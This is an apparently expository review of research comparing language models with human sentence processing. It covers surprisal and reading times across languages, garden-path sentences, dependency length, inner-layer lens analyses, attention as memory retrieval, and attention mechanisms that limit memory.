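Better prediction doesn't always improve a model's fit to human reading times, as an early study of Japanese showed. Kuribayashi and colleagues trained a matching set of 111 Japanese models. Among those with a perplexity above 400, better prediction went with better fit, as in English. Below 400 the relationship reversed, with a correlation of 0.53 between perplexity and fit. The model with the best fit was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the text for only 1,000 updates.

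They suggest that the languages differ in how evenly readers spread their effort. Reading times vary more within a Japanese sentence than within an English one, and training may push a model toward surprisals that are too even. The Japanese data are also much smaller, with 6,009 observations against 214,955 in English, and each covers a whole phrase instead of a word. A similar reversal later appeared in English, which suggests that the languages differed partly in when the decline begins.

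Wilcox and colleagues looked for the same relationship across languages instead of within one. They found no significant correlation (−0.19) between how well the multilingual model predicted a language and how well it predicted reading times in that language. This is a weak test, because it covers only 11 languages and perplexities are hard to compare between them.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal in Mandarin, but one of them used small datasets and models trained mainly on other languages. With more than 570,000 observations, Zhu and colleagues found that surprisal from every model improved predictions of reading times. The table shows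 the total gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. Larger datasets give larger gains, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
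| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fit reading times for the novel better, with no sign of a reversal. For the news reports, a medium-sized model fit best, and for the encyclopedia passages, the largest model fit worst by far. The largest model's fit to the news reading times peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens of training, close to the English figure, but its fit to the encyclopedia reading times peaked after only about 170 million.

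These results are a problem for every general explanation of the reversal. As training continued, the largest model's resemblance to trigrams fell by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell by 3 percent on the novel and 24 percent on the news. Moving away from simple statistics therefore can't be enough to cause the decline. Superhuman knowledge may explain more of the pattern. News and encyclopedia articles are full of facts that a model may know but a reader may not, whereas most of the people and events in a novel are invented. But the same characters also recur over hundreds of pages of a novel, which should give a model with perfect recall a large advantage over human readers.

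Genre may not be the cause. Zhu and colleagues used only one novel, so they can't separate the effect of its genre from those of its other features. In English, Michaelov and Levy found that the models most like n-grams best matched readers of a novel, as well as readers of shorter passages. The reversal probably depends on the text and the readers as well as the model, so a single dataset can't establish it for a whole language.

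### Garden-path sentences

Few sentences in ordinary text strain a reader much. Garden-path sentences do, and models underestimate their difficulty by far more than they underestimate the difficulty of names. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers take "fed" as the main verb until they reach "was". The sentence means that someone fed the lamb to the girl, and adding "who was" before "fed" would make this clear.

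*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes the largest test, in which Huang and colleagues (2024) collected reading times from 2,000 people. When the sentence was ambiguous, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words, and GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. In ordinary sentences, each bit of GPT-2's surprisal adds roughly 2 milliseconds to reading time, so the predicted slowdown was only about 8 milliseconds.

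At that rate, a 300-millisecond slowdown would require the ambiguity to add about 150 bits of surprisal, or 50 for each of the three words. Each word would need to be a thousand trillion times less likely than in the clear version. Even a reader with rather extreme expectations about grammar would not normally find the words that improbable.

Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen reported the same kind of shortfall in 2021 and concluded that prediction alone can't explain the slowdown. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) tried to fix this by giving grammar more weight. It separated the surprise of a word's grammatical role from the surprise of the word itself, but the predicted slowdowns were still too small. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes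 from revising one's interpretation of the sentence's structure. It adds that surprisal also fails to predict which types of garden path are harder than others.

Oh and Linzen suggest that words are less surprising to a model because it can hold several sentence structures in memory at once. Timkey and colleagues tested this with a type of network that builds explicit grammatical trees, which let them control how many analyses it kept after each word. As they reduced the number from 1,000 to one, the predicted slowdowns grew but remained far smaller than the human ones. The slowdowns were still too small even when the researchers deleted every correct analysis. A limit on the number of analyses therefore explains little of the gap, and Timkey and colleagues conclude that people probably need additional time to reanalyze the sentence.

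Yoshida and colleagues raise another possibility, that surprisal theory is right and language models have different expectations from people. They further trained three versions of GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that the models' surprisals predicted human reading times. The adjusted models then captured the slowdowns in new sentences with different verbs. Training on one type of garden path improved predictions for the others, and the models also predicted ordinary reading times better.

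This shows that a language model can produce the human slowdowns through surprisal, but not that people have such expectations, because the researchers used reading times to create the surprisals that were supposed to explain them. The models with adjusted expectations also still failed to predict difficulties that probably come from memory.

Distribution matching predicts that ordinary models will fall short here. A model learns from text how often "fed the lamb" is part of a relative clause, and its surprisal reflects those odds, but the text doesn't record how long readers took to recover from the wrong interpretation.

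### Dependency length and surprisal

Long dependencies test memory more directly than garden paths, which involve changing an interpretation. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) measured how long 475 English speakers took to read a main verb at different distances from its subject. The shortest version began "The violinist leaves the stage". Others put a phrase or one or two relative clauses between the subject and "leaves", as in "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage".

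The researchers also predicted the slowdowns from surprisal, using conversion rates from the stories data and allowing for delayed effects of the preceding words. Besides transformers, they tested Mamba, a recent design that compresses earlier text into a running summary instead of storing every word. The table shows times at the main verb in milliseconds.

| Between subject and verb | Words | Reading time | Actual slowdown | Predicted by Pythia-1.4B | Predicted by Mamba-130M |
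|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 490 | – | – | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 512 | 22 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Subject relative clause | 4 | 539 | 49 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Object relative clause | 4 | 583 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two subject relative clauses | 9 | 504 | 14 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Two object relative clauses | 9 | 553 | 63 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Neither model predicts a slowdown of even half a millisecond. Only four of the models tested gave a usable conversion rate, and all four failed in this way.

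In a separate analysis, Nusbaumer and colleagues tested whether dependency length helps to explain reading times once surprisal is in the regression. They started with word length and frequency (M0), added surprisal (M1), and then added dependency length (M2). At each step they calculated χ², twice the total gain in log-likelihood. Values above 3.84 are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table shows the results at the main verb.

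| Models | χ² from adding surprisal | χ² from then adding dependency length |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 0.02–0.08 | 20.5–20.6 |
| GPT-2 | 27.8–43.4 | 5.0–8.1 |
| Pythia | 20.3–25.3 | 9.2–10.6 |
| Mamba | 18.2–23.5 | 9.4–11.3 |

N-gram surprisal doesn't help predict reading times at the verb, because the subject is usually too far back to be in the model's context. Surprisal from the neural models does help, and it explains at least part of the effect of dependency length. Dependency length still improves the predictions in every case. Over all the words in the sentences, however, every model's surprisal had nearly the same correlation with reading times, between 0.51 and 0.53. A test on whole texts would therefore miss the effect of having the subject in the model's context.

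Neither increasing model size nor using the Mamba design closed the gap. The smallest Mamba had the highest correlation with reading times at the verb in the nine-word sentences (0.41), which might reflect its compressed memory. But the larger Mambas didn't have this advantage, so chance or differences in training could also explain the result.

Nusbaumer and colleagues conclude that models capture the effort of prediction but not the effort of connecting distant words. The comparison between the four-word conditions is the best support for this conclusion, because the relative clauses slow readers more than the phrase does even though the distance is the same. But even in that comparison, the word before "leaves" is a noun in some conditions and a verb in others. The three regressions don't include the preceding word, so some of the extra time after "followed" may be left over from reading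 that verb.

The effect of distance is less clear. Averaged over the conditions, people took about 544 milliseconds at four words and 528 at nine, so a longer dependency was not always harder. People read faster with two relative clauses than with one, for both types of clause, and none of the models predicted this. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers adapt to the structure after meeting it once in the sentence. A simpler possibility is that people speed up as they move through a sentence, and the verb comes five words later when there are two clauses. Readers may also stop trying to connect the words of a doubly nested sentence, as the missing-verb illusion suggests. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding words before the subject, so that the verb always appears at the same position, and asking readers who did what.

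## Do the internal workings of models resemble human sentence processing?

Most comparisons between language models and readers use the model's final output probabilities. A transformer computes these through a series of layers, so an inner layer could resemble human processing even if the final probabilities don't.

Probabilities from the early layers of large models often fit human reading times better than those from the final layers, and people read more slowly at words where a model spreads its attention widely. Neither result establishes a shared memory limit. Early layers may fit well only because their predictions are cruder, and attention can spread out for reasons other than interference. Experiments that change a model's internals give firmer evidence about how it works, and they have shown both differences from people and similarities.

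### Reading a prediction from an inner layer

For each word, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds an update to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for each item in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies this last step early:

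p(next word) = softmax(LayerNorm(h) × W)

Here h is the vector after the chosen layer, LayerNorm rescales it, W is the model's own output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens assumes that inner layers encode words the same way as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In two of the models they examined, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last word the model had read. In another model, the lens consistently favored some words over others, and for most layers its overall word frequencies differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

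Their tuned lens adds a conversion step for each layer:

p(next word) = softmax(LayerNorm(A × h + b) × W)

They trained A and b to bring each layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model itself. This greatly reduced the bias. When they removed the information the lens relied on most from the model's vectors, the model's own output tended to change a lot too. The tuned lens therefore reads information that the model uses, although the model itself never uses the predictions the lens makes from inner layers.

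### Early layers, late layers and human responses

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. They measured how much the surprisal from each layer improved predictions of human data. The data included reading times, the N400, and times from the Maze task, in which people choose between the correct next word and an unsuitable one.

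The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood per observation, multiplied by 1,000, for the tuned lens. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Text | Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper editorials | Gaze duration | 17.1 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Ten stories | Self-paced reading | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Ten stories | Maze | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
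| UCL corpus | Gaze duration | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| UCL corpus | N400 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Filler sentences from an experiment | Gaze duration | 8.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Filler sentences from an experiment | Maze | 10.0 | 52.0 | 88.6 |

The ten stories are the clearest comparison, because the text is the same in both rows. When people pressed a key to reveal each word, the first layers fit their reading times almost three times as well as the last. When they had to choose each word, the last layers fit four times as well as the first. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to fast, shallow processing and later layers to slower, fuller processing. This could explain why large models predict the N400 well but reading times poorly, since earlier studies mostly used the final layer to predict reading times.

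The filler sentences are an exception, because for them the last layers also fit gaze durations best. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that these sentences may be more complex. If so, the advantage of early layers may not extend to syntactically difficult sentences, where memory should matter most. The pattern also did not clearly hold for some other measures, such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it.

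Brain recordings show a similar order. Research on the *temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* recorded people's brain activity with electrodes as they listened to a 30-minute story. Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 corresponded to later activity, particularly in language areas. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) removed one linguistic property at a time from a model's vectors to test which information such matches depend on. Removing syntactic properties, such as the depth of a sentence's structure, had the largest effect on how the match varied across layers.

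These studies predict brain activity from whole vectors instead of surprisal. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that this complicates comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a regression more predictors.

### Choosing the best layer

When Kuribayashi and colleagues took the best layer from each model, the disadvantage of large models mostly disappeared. Larger models fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones, except for the Maze times on the ten stories. In a further test on gaze durations in 13 languages, the best layer was usually not the last, but larger models still fit worse in several languages.

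This comparison gives large models an advantage, because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the human data. The models have between 6 and 64 layers. If every layer's score includes some random error, the best of 64 will tend to look better than the best of 6 even when no layer is truly better. This advantage is smaller than it would be with 64 independent tries, because neighboring layers give similar predictions.

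Kuribayashi and colleagues partly answer this objection by counting how many inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the same family of models. For models with at least a billion parameters, the share was typically about 80 percent. On the editorials, it was 78 percent for the model with 66 billion parameters, but zero for a Pythia model with one billion. A single layer that did well by chance can't explain these results, so inner layers probably fit reading times better than final ones in most large models. The claim that large models fit better than small ones is less certain. Researchers could test it by using one group of readers' data to choose a layer and another group's data to measure its fit.

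The evidence for the largest models also depends on the logit lens, which is less reliable than the tuned lens. The largest model with a tuned lens had 12 billion parameters. All the larger models belong to the OPT family, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the smallest OPT model.

### Does an early layer have limited memory?

Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that early layers resemble readers because both make limited use of context. As evidence, they found that surprisal from earlier layers more closely resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the preceding one. The correlation between a layer's depth and its resemblance to the bigram model was −0.92.

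However, an early layer does not show a memory limit, because attention can reach all the earlier words from the first layer onward, and later layers use them. An early layer is therefore closer to a reader who has not yet worked out what the context implies than to one who has forgotten it. That may be a good description of someone whose eyes are about to leave a word.

The result may not require a transformer. The baseline regressions included word length and frequency but not bigram surprisal, so some of the early layers' success could come from information that a simple count of word pairs also provides. Adding bigram surprisal to the baseline would show how much of that success remains.

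The words on which inner layers do better also suggest a difference in knowledge. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that switching from the last layer to the best one reduced errors most for long and rare words, which the final layers of large models often predict too well. An early layer may not have retrieved the relevant facts yet.

Sentences with long dependencies would be a harder test of the memory explanation. Nusbaumer and colleagues found that n-gram surprisal did not help predict reading times at a verb separated from its subject. Early layers that behave like bigram models should fail there too, even though they do well on ordinary text.

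*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* proposes measuring how much each new word in a garden-path sentence changes the probabilities of different sentence structures, ignoring the particular words in them. This change can be large even when the word is predictable, or small when it is surprising. If readers' difficulty depends on this change, word probabilities from any layer of a model will measure the wrong thing.

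### Attention as memory retrieval

Researchers can compare models with human memory more directly by examining how a model finds earlier words. In the theory of cue-based retrieval, a word's features serve as cues for retrieving the earlier word it depends on. A verb such as "was complaining" needs a subject that can complain, so it provides cues for a noun that is both a subject and animate. Retrieval is harder when several items match the cues.

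Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, give an example from an earlier experiment by Julie Van Dyke:

- the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse was complaining
- the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining

People read "was complaining" more slowly in the second version, where "warehouse" is also a subject and so matches one of the verb's cues and competes with "resident". In the first version, "warehouse" matches neither cue.

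The same theory can explain why people tend to accept "The key to the cabinets were rusty". Readers might store the subject as plural, or they might store it correctly but retrieve the wrong noun when they reach the verb. Wagers, Lau and Phillips concluded from seven experiments that the error arises during retrieval.

Attention in a transformer is similar to retrieval in psychologists' models of human memory. The current word produces a vector called a query, and each earlier word has a vector called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its word receives. Psychologists usually choose a few features for their models by hand, such as whether a noun is singular, whereas a transformer learns its features by predicting text.

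Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, used this parallel to study interference in GPT-2. They found that a distractor with the same number as an incorrect verb or reflexive pronoun lowered that word's surprisal, just as it speeds up human reading. They also proposed measuring interference by how widely attention spreads over the earlier words. Oh and Schuler later adapted this measure to ordinary text. For n earlier words with attention weights a that sum to one, it is:

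normalized attention entropy = −(Σ a × log₂ a) / log₂ n

In this example with invented weights, a verb follows four words. If one noun gets a weight of 0.85 and the other three words get 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.42. If two nouns get 0.45 each and the other two words get 0.05 each, the entropy rises to 0.73. Equal weights give the maximum of 1.

*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) extends this approach to more languages. But it uses attention from models like BERT, which process the words on both sides of the verb, so their attention can depend on words a reader hasn't reached yet.

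The parallel has limits even in models that process text from left to right. A reader who retrieves the wrong noun has mistaken one item for another, whereas attention averages all the items. Wide attention may also be useful, for example when a head collects information about the topic from many words.

### Attention over words and attention over phrases

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether people retrieve individual words or larger grammatical units. They compared a standard transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which generates a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. When the Transformer Grammar completes a phrase, such as "the blue bird", it combines the phrase into a single vector and can then attend to that vector but not to the separate words.

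Both networks had 252 million parameters and were trained on the same 42 million tokens of newspaper text. The researchers tested whether attention entropy improved predictions of how long 180 people spent on each word of the ten stories. Their baseline already included surprisal from both networks, word frequencies, and the number of unfinished elements a reader would have to hold in memory.

| Network | Total gain in log-likelihood | Increase in reading time per standard deviation of entropy |
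|---|---|---|
| Transformer Grammar | 96.3 | 2.9 ms |
| Standard transformer | 35.2 | 1.8 ms |

Including both measures was better than including either alone. The Transformer Grammar did better at several kinds of verbs, where a reader has to find the subject. The standard transformer did better only at possessive pronouns such as "her". Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people keep two kinds of memory, one of grammatical structures and one of word strings, and that attention is a good model of retrieval from both.

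The effects are small compared with the 335 milliseconds that readers spent on an average word. The Transformer Grammar also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it the correct structure of each sentence, including parts that a reader could not yet know. A version that considered several possible structures gave similar results, so this is a less serious concern.

Combining phrases into single vectors contributed less than the structure itself. A network that generated the same structures without combining phrases had a gain of 86.3, compared with 96.1 for the full version, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

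Yoshida and colleagues added a measure of how far back the relevant phrase was, to check that entropy measures interference and not decay. Entropy remained a strong predictor, with an effect of 2.9 milliseconds, while distance added only 0.3. This rules out distance as the explanation for the entropy effect, but it doesn't show that similar items were competing. To show that, researchers would need to vary how similar the nouns are, as Van Dyke did, and test whether entropy and reading times rise together.

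This is better evidence of a human-like process than a match in surprisal, because it concerns how a system finds information as well as what it predicts. But the closer match came from a network with grammatical structure built into its memory. The attention of ordinary language models, which lack this design, explained much less.

### Center embedding inside a model

If nested sentences strain a model's memory, its internal representations might show it. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, compared sentences such as these in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

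- The politicians advised the potters that were waiting.
- The potters that the politicians advised were waiting.

The second sentence has a center-embedded clause, and all six models gave sentences of this kind higher surprisal per token. Baroni and colleagues then estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is the number of independent ways in which they vary. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. The researchers treat a higher intrinsic dimension as a sign that the material is more complex for the model.

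Center-embedded sentences had a higher dimension only in the earlier layers. The difference usually disappeared by the middle layers, where the models' representations are richest, and in four of the six models it then reversed. The reversal may be because the researchers measured the vector of the last word, which is inside the relative clause in the first sentence but not in the second.

This is hard to interpret as memory load, because a higher dimension could mean that a model is keeping more information, whereas a memory limit should make it lose some. The researchers also found that each set of vectors predicted the other about equally well, with no sign that the center-embedded versions contained less information. Removing layers one at a time was no more likely to change the models' next-word predictions for center-embedded sentences than for the others.

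People can also manage these sentences, which have only eight words and one embedded clause. The results suggest that light nesting causes these models little difficulty, but they don't show what happens when nesting is too deep for a reader to follow.

### Changing a model's internals

Researchers can test whether a particular internal process produces a model's predictions by changing that process and seeing whether the predictions change as expected. A correlation with reading times can't show this.

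Gong's experiment with random letters tested what causes interference in the models. Concentrating their attention barely reduced their errors, so widely spread attention wasn't the main cause, at least in that task. If the same is true of sentences, attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, could predict human reading times without measuring what causes interference in the model.

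In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used sparse autoencoders to intervene on how language models process syntax. These are small networks that break a model's vectors into thousands of features, most of which are inactive at any given time. Many features have a clear meaning. In Pythia-70M, for instance, some respond to subjects, others to objects or the ends of clauses.

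Given "After the politician signed the bill", the model assigned a higher probability to a comma than to "was", so it was treating "the bill" as the object of "signed". Hanna and Mueller switched on the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features, and adjusted the features for the end of a clause. This made "was" more likely than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect, so the model uses grammatical information to choose between the two readings.

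The model also keeps both readings of an ambiguous sentence available, with more than half of the features for each reading active. Some psychologists think people also consider several readings in parallel, but others disagree. Other influential features had little to do with grammar, including some that simply detect the word "the". The features that Hanna and Mueller identified reproduce the model's preferences only roughly, so important parts of the process remain unknown.

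The same method could test for interference in nested sentences. Researchers could make a model's vectors for the competing nouns less alike, without changing the words or the distances between them, and see whether the model gets better at predicting the last verb. The rarity of nested sentences couldn't explain an improvement, so it would be evidence of interference.

Hanna and Mueller found a clearer difference between the model and people in what happens after a misreading. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions about complete garden-path sentences, and it answered 71 to 83 percent correctly, depending on the type of sentence. On one common account, a person who discovers the mistake builds a new analysis of the sentence. But Gemma's answers hardly depended on the subject and object features it had used while reading, and they found no new syntactic features in their place. Many of the features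 that most affected its answers promoted "yes" or "no", and some of the "yes" features also respond to phrases like "Of course".

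## Does limiting a model's memory make it more human-like?

Researchers can build a memory limit into a language model and test whether the model becomes more human-like, rather than look for signs of a limit in a finished model. This tests the memory explanation most directly because it adds the supposed cause. If ordinary language models already have the limit that shapes human reading, adding another should make little difference.

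Large trained models fit human reading times better when researchers hide most of the earlier text from them. In the broadest comparison of small models, however, no memory limit significantly improved the fit. Several limits do help small models learn grammar, but learning grammar better doesn't necessarily make a model fit reading times better.

### Four ways to limit attention

An ordinary transformer scores each earlier word j by how well its key matches the query of the current word i:

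score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the length of the two vectors. The model raises e to the power of each score to get an unnormalized weight, then divides each weight by the total of all the weights.

**A short window** sets the score of every word at distance N or more to minus infinity, so its weight is zero. The window applies to each layer separately, so a model with L layers can still pass information along from up to L × (N − 1) positions back. With N = 5, that is 8 positions for two layers and 48 for twelve.

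**ALiBi**, short for Attention with Linear Biases, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d − m × (i − j)

With a slope m of 0.5, a word ten positions back loses 5 points, which multiplies its unnormalized weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. The previous word loses only 0.5 points and keeps 61 percent of its weight. The more distant word can still receive more weight than the previous one if it matches well enough to score over 4.5 points higher before these deductions.

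**A forgetting gate** makes the penalty depend on which words come in between:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + Σ log f_k

The sum runs over every word k after j, up to and including i. The network computes each f_k, a number between 0 and 1, from the word itself. If every f were 0.61, the result would be the same as ALiBi with a slope of 0.5. But the network can learn to give most words an f close to 1 and a few words a much lower one. A word with an f of 0.01 would nearly erase everything before it.

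**Stick-breaking attention** works backward from the current word and lets each earlier word take a share of the attention that is left:

weight(i, j) = g_ij × Π (1 − g_ik), where g_ij = σ((q_i · k_j) / √d)

The product covers the words between j and i, and σ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two nouns before a verb both have a g of 0.8 and the other words have a g of 0. The nearer noun gets a weight of 0.8 and the farther one gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, whereas ordinary attention would weight them equally.

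In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the first two mechanisms to represent forgetting with distance and the last two to represent interference. The last two match human interference only loosely. A forgetting gate does not compare the intervening word with the word the model needs, so a similar noun may interfere no more than a dissimilar one. Stick-breaking does depend on similarity, but only words nearer than the target can take attention from it, whereas people also confuse a subject with a noun farther back, as in "the marines that the officer were training".

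### Cutting the context of trained models

The simplest way to limit a model's memory is to delete earlier words from its input. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi and colleagues computed surprisal from contexts ranging from the whole sentence so far down to one preceding word, and measured how well that surprisal predicted gaze durations. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood per word, multiplied by 1,000. The English and Japanese figures come from different datasets, so they are not comparable.

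| Language | Model | Parameters | Whole sentence so far | One preceding word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| English | GPT-2 large | 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| English | GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| English | GPT-2 small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| English | Smaller transformer | 29 million | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| English | LSTM | 27 million | 7.4 | 7.5 |
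| Japanese | Medium transformer | 335 million | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Japanese | Smaller transformer | 29 million | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Japanese | LSTM | 27 million | 10.6 | 11.9 |

In English, the largest models gained most from limiting context, and the smallest gained almost nothing. With one word of context, GPT-2 XL did as well as the LSTM with the whole sentence. Limiting context therefore seems mainly to undo the disadvantage of large models. In Japanese, though, even the smallest models improved.

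Forgetting is only one possible explanation for this result. Michaelov and Levy propose another, that the eyes move on before readers have used the wider context. A model with less context also makes less confident predictions, and Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that lowering confidence in some other way might help just as much. Their data give some evidence against this. Models with nearly the same perplexity could differ in fit, so fit did not depend only on how accurate the predictions were.

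A reader has to connect the word that ends a long dependency to something far back, so reading times on these words should show whether readers use distant context. In English, a model given the whole sentence predicted how long people looked at these words no better than a model given one word of context. In Japanese, the whole sentence helped when the average distance was two or three words, but not when it was longer. These results are puzzling if readers retrieve the distant word when they reach the end of the dependency, though their gaze may move on too early for gaze durations to show it.

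Testing with repeated passages separates the effects of memory from those of general knowledge more cleanly. Transformers predict these passages much better than people do. When Vaidya and colleagues made GPT-2's attention decay with distance, its predictions for repeated text became closer to people's, according to Thamma and Heilbron (2025) in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*.

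### Training with a recency bias

A model trained with full access to its context may perform poorly when it loses that access. Researchers can avoid this by applying the limit throughout training.

Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, compared ALiBi with a bias that Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli had added to a trained GPT-2. De Varda and Marelli reported that their bias improved predictions of reading times. Clark and colleagues give its formula as:

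score(i, j) = α × e^(−λ(i − j)) + (1 − α) × (q_i · k_j) / √d

De Varda and Marelli chose the values that best fit one set of reading times, α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86. With λ that large, the exponential is 1 for the current word and practically zero for the word before it. The bias is therefore practically the same for the previous word and a word fifty positions back, so the better predictions did not come from gradual forgetting. The bias adds 0.37 to the current word's score and multiplies every match score by 0.63, which spreads attention more evenly.

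Clark and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on about 2.1 billion tokens and tested them on six English reading-time datasets. The table shows the total gain in log-likelihood from adding each model's surprisal.

| Bias | Added only after training | Present during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,149 |
| De Varda and Marelli's | 2,131 | 2,115 |
| ALiBi, different slope for each head | 2,088 | 2,553 |
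| ALiBi, same slope for all heads (m = 1) | 1,951 | 2,288 |

ALiBi raised the total by 19 percent, but only when the model trained with it. The models trained with a bias also lacked the ordinary model's encoding of word positions. Removing that encoding can't explain the improvement by itself, because a model without it and with almost no distance penalty scored 2,129.

The four heads in each layer had slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. At a distance of ten tokens, the penalty leaves a word with 8, 54, 86 and 96 percent of its attention weight before normalization, respectively. The heads with steep slopes attended most to a verb's subject or object, which tends to be close, while a flatter head did more to link pronouns with earlier nouns. The best model therefore kept distant words available in some heads while favoring recent words in others.

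The improvement was also uneven. About 60 percent of it came from an Agatha Christie novel that 14 people had read, which supplied only a fifth of the observations. Results on the newspaper editorials hardly changed, although a shorter context had helped GPT-2 on those texts. The ALiBi model also predicted the next word better than the ordinary one. Among models this small, better prediction usually brings a better fit to reading times, so ALiBi may have improved the fit by helping the model learn better.

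### Limits on retrieval and storage

Distance may be the wrong thing to limit if human difficulty comes mainly from interference. In 2023, William Timkey and Tal Linzen built a recurrent network with a single attention head, whereas transformers use many in parallel. According to Clark and colleagues, distracting nouns affected the network's attention and surprisal when they matched the target in number or meaning. Bu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Xu, Dillon and Futrell among the studies in which limiting what a model can represent improved predictions of human behavior.

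Oh and Linzen argue that forgetting by distance alone, or by word frequency alone, is too simple. They suggest models that forget whole phrases instead of single tokens, models with a retrieval bottleneck, and a return to recurrent networks, which have to compress earlier text. These designs are closer to theories of human memory than a distance penalty is.

### A comparison of the mechanisms

Most of the positive results come from one mechanism and one kind of model. Bu and colleagues tested all four mechanisms under the same conditions. They trained two-layer and four-layer transformers on three English datasets. Two contained text similar to what children hear and read (10 million and 100 million tokens), and the third contained mostly web text (2 billion tokens). They trained each model three times from different random starting points and tested the models on the same six reading-time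 datasets as Clark and colleagues.

| Mechanism | Fit to reading times compared with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| Window of 2, 3 or 5 tokens | Significantly worse in all six settings |
| ALiBi | Higher in two settings, lower in four, never significantly better |
| Forgetting gate | Above ALiBi in all six settings, never significantly better than the ordinary model |
| Stick-breaking | Above ALiBi in four settings, never significantly better than the ordinary model |

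Either the forgetting gate or stick-breaking ranked first in five of the six settings. Bu and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that intervening words matter more than distance. The evidence is weak because the differences were not significant and neither mechanism closely resembles interference in people.

The ALiBi result conflicts with that of Clark and colleagues, who found a clear improvement in a two-layer model trained on 2 billion tokens of the same web text. Bu and colleagues found that ALiBi did worse than the ordinary model in that setting. They used a different base architecture, went through the training text ten times instead of once, and included more controls in their regressions.

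The two groups also used different significance tests. Clark and colleagues pooled all the observations and tested whether ALiBi's errors were smaller overall. Bu and colleagues tested whether an improvement was consistent across readers and documents. An improvement that comes mostly from one novel could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The second test better indicates whether the result would hold for new texts and readers, so I would not count ALiBi as an established improvement.

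### What small models can show

Shortening the context improved the fit to reading times for large pretrained models but worsened it for the small models that Bu and colleagues trained from scratch. These results are compatible if fit rises and then falls as models get better at predicting text. GPT-2 XL would then be too good at prediction to match readers, so removing context improves its fit, while a two-layer model would not be good enough, so removing context worsens its fit. Across the models Bu and colleagues compared, lower perplexity went with better fit (correlation −0.92).

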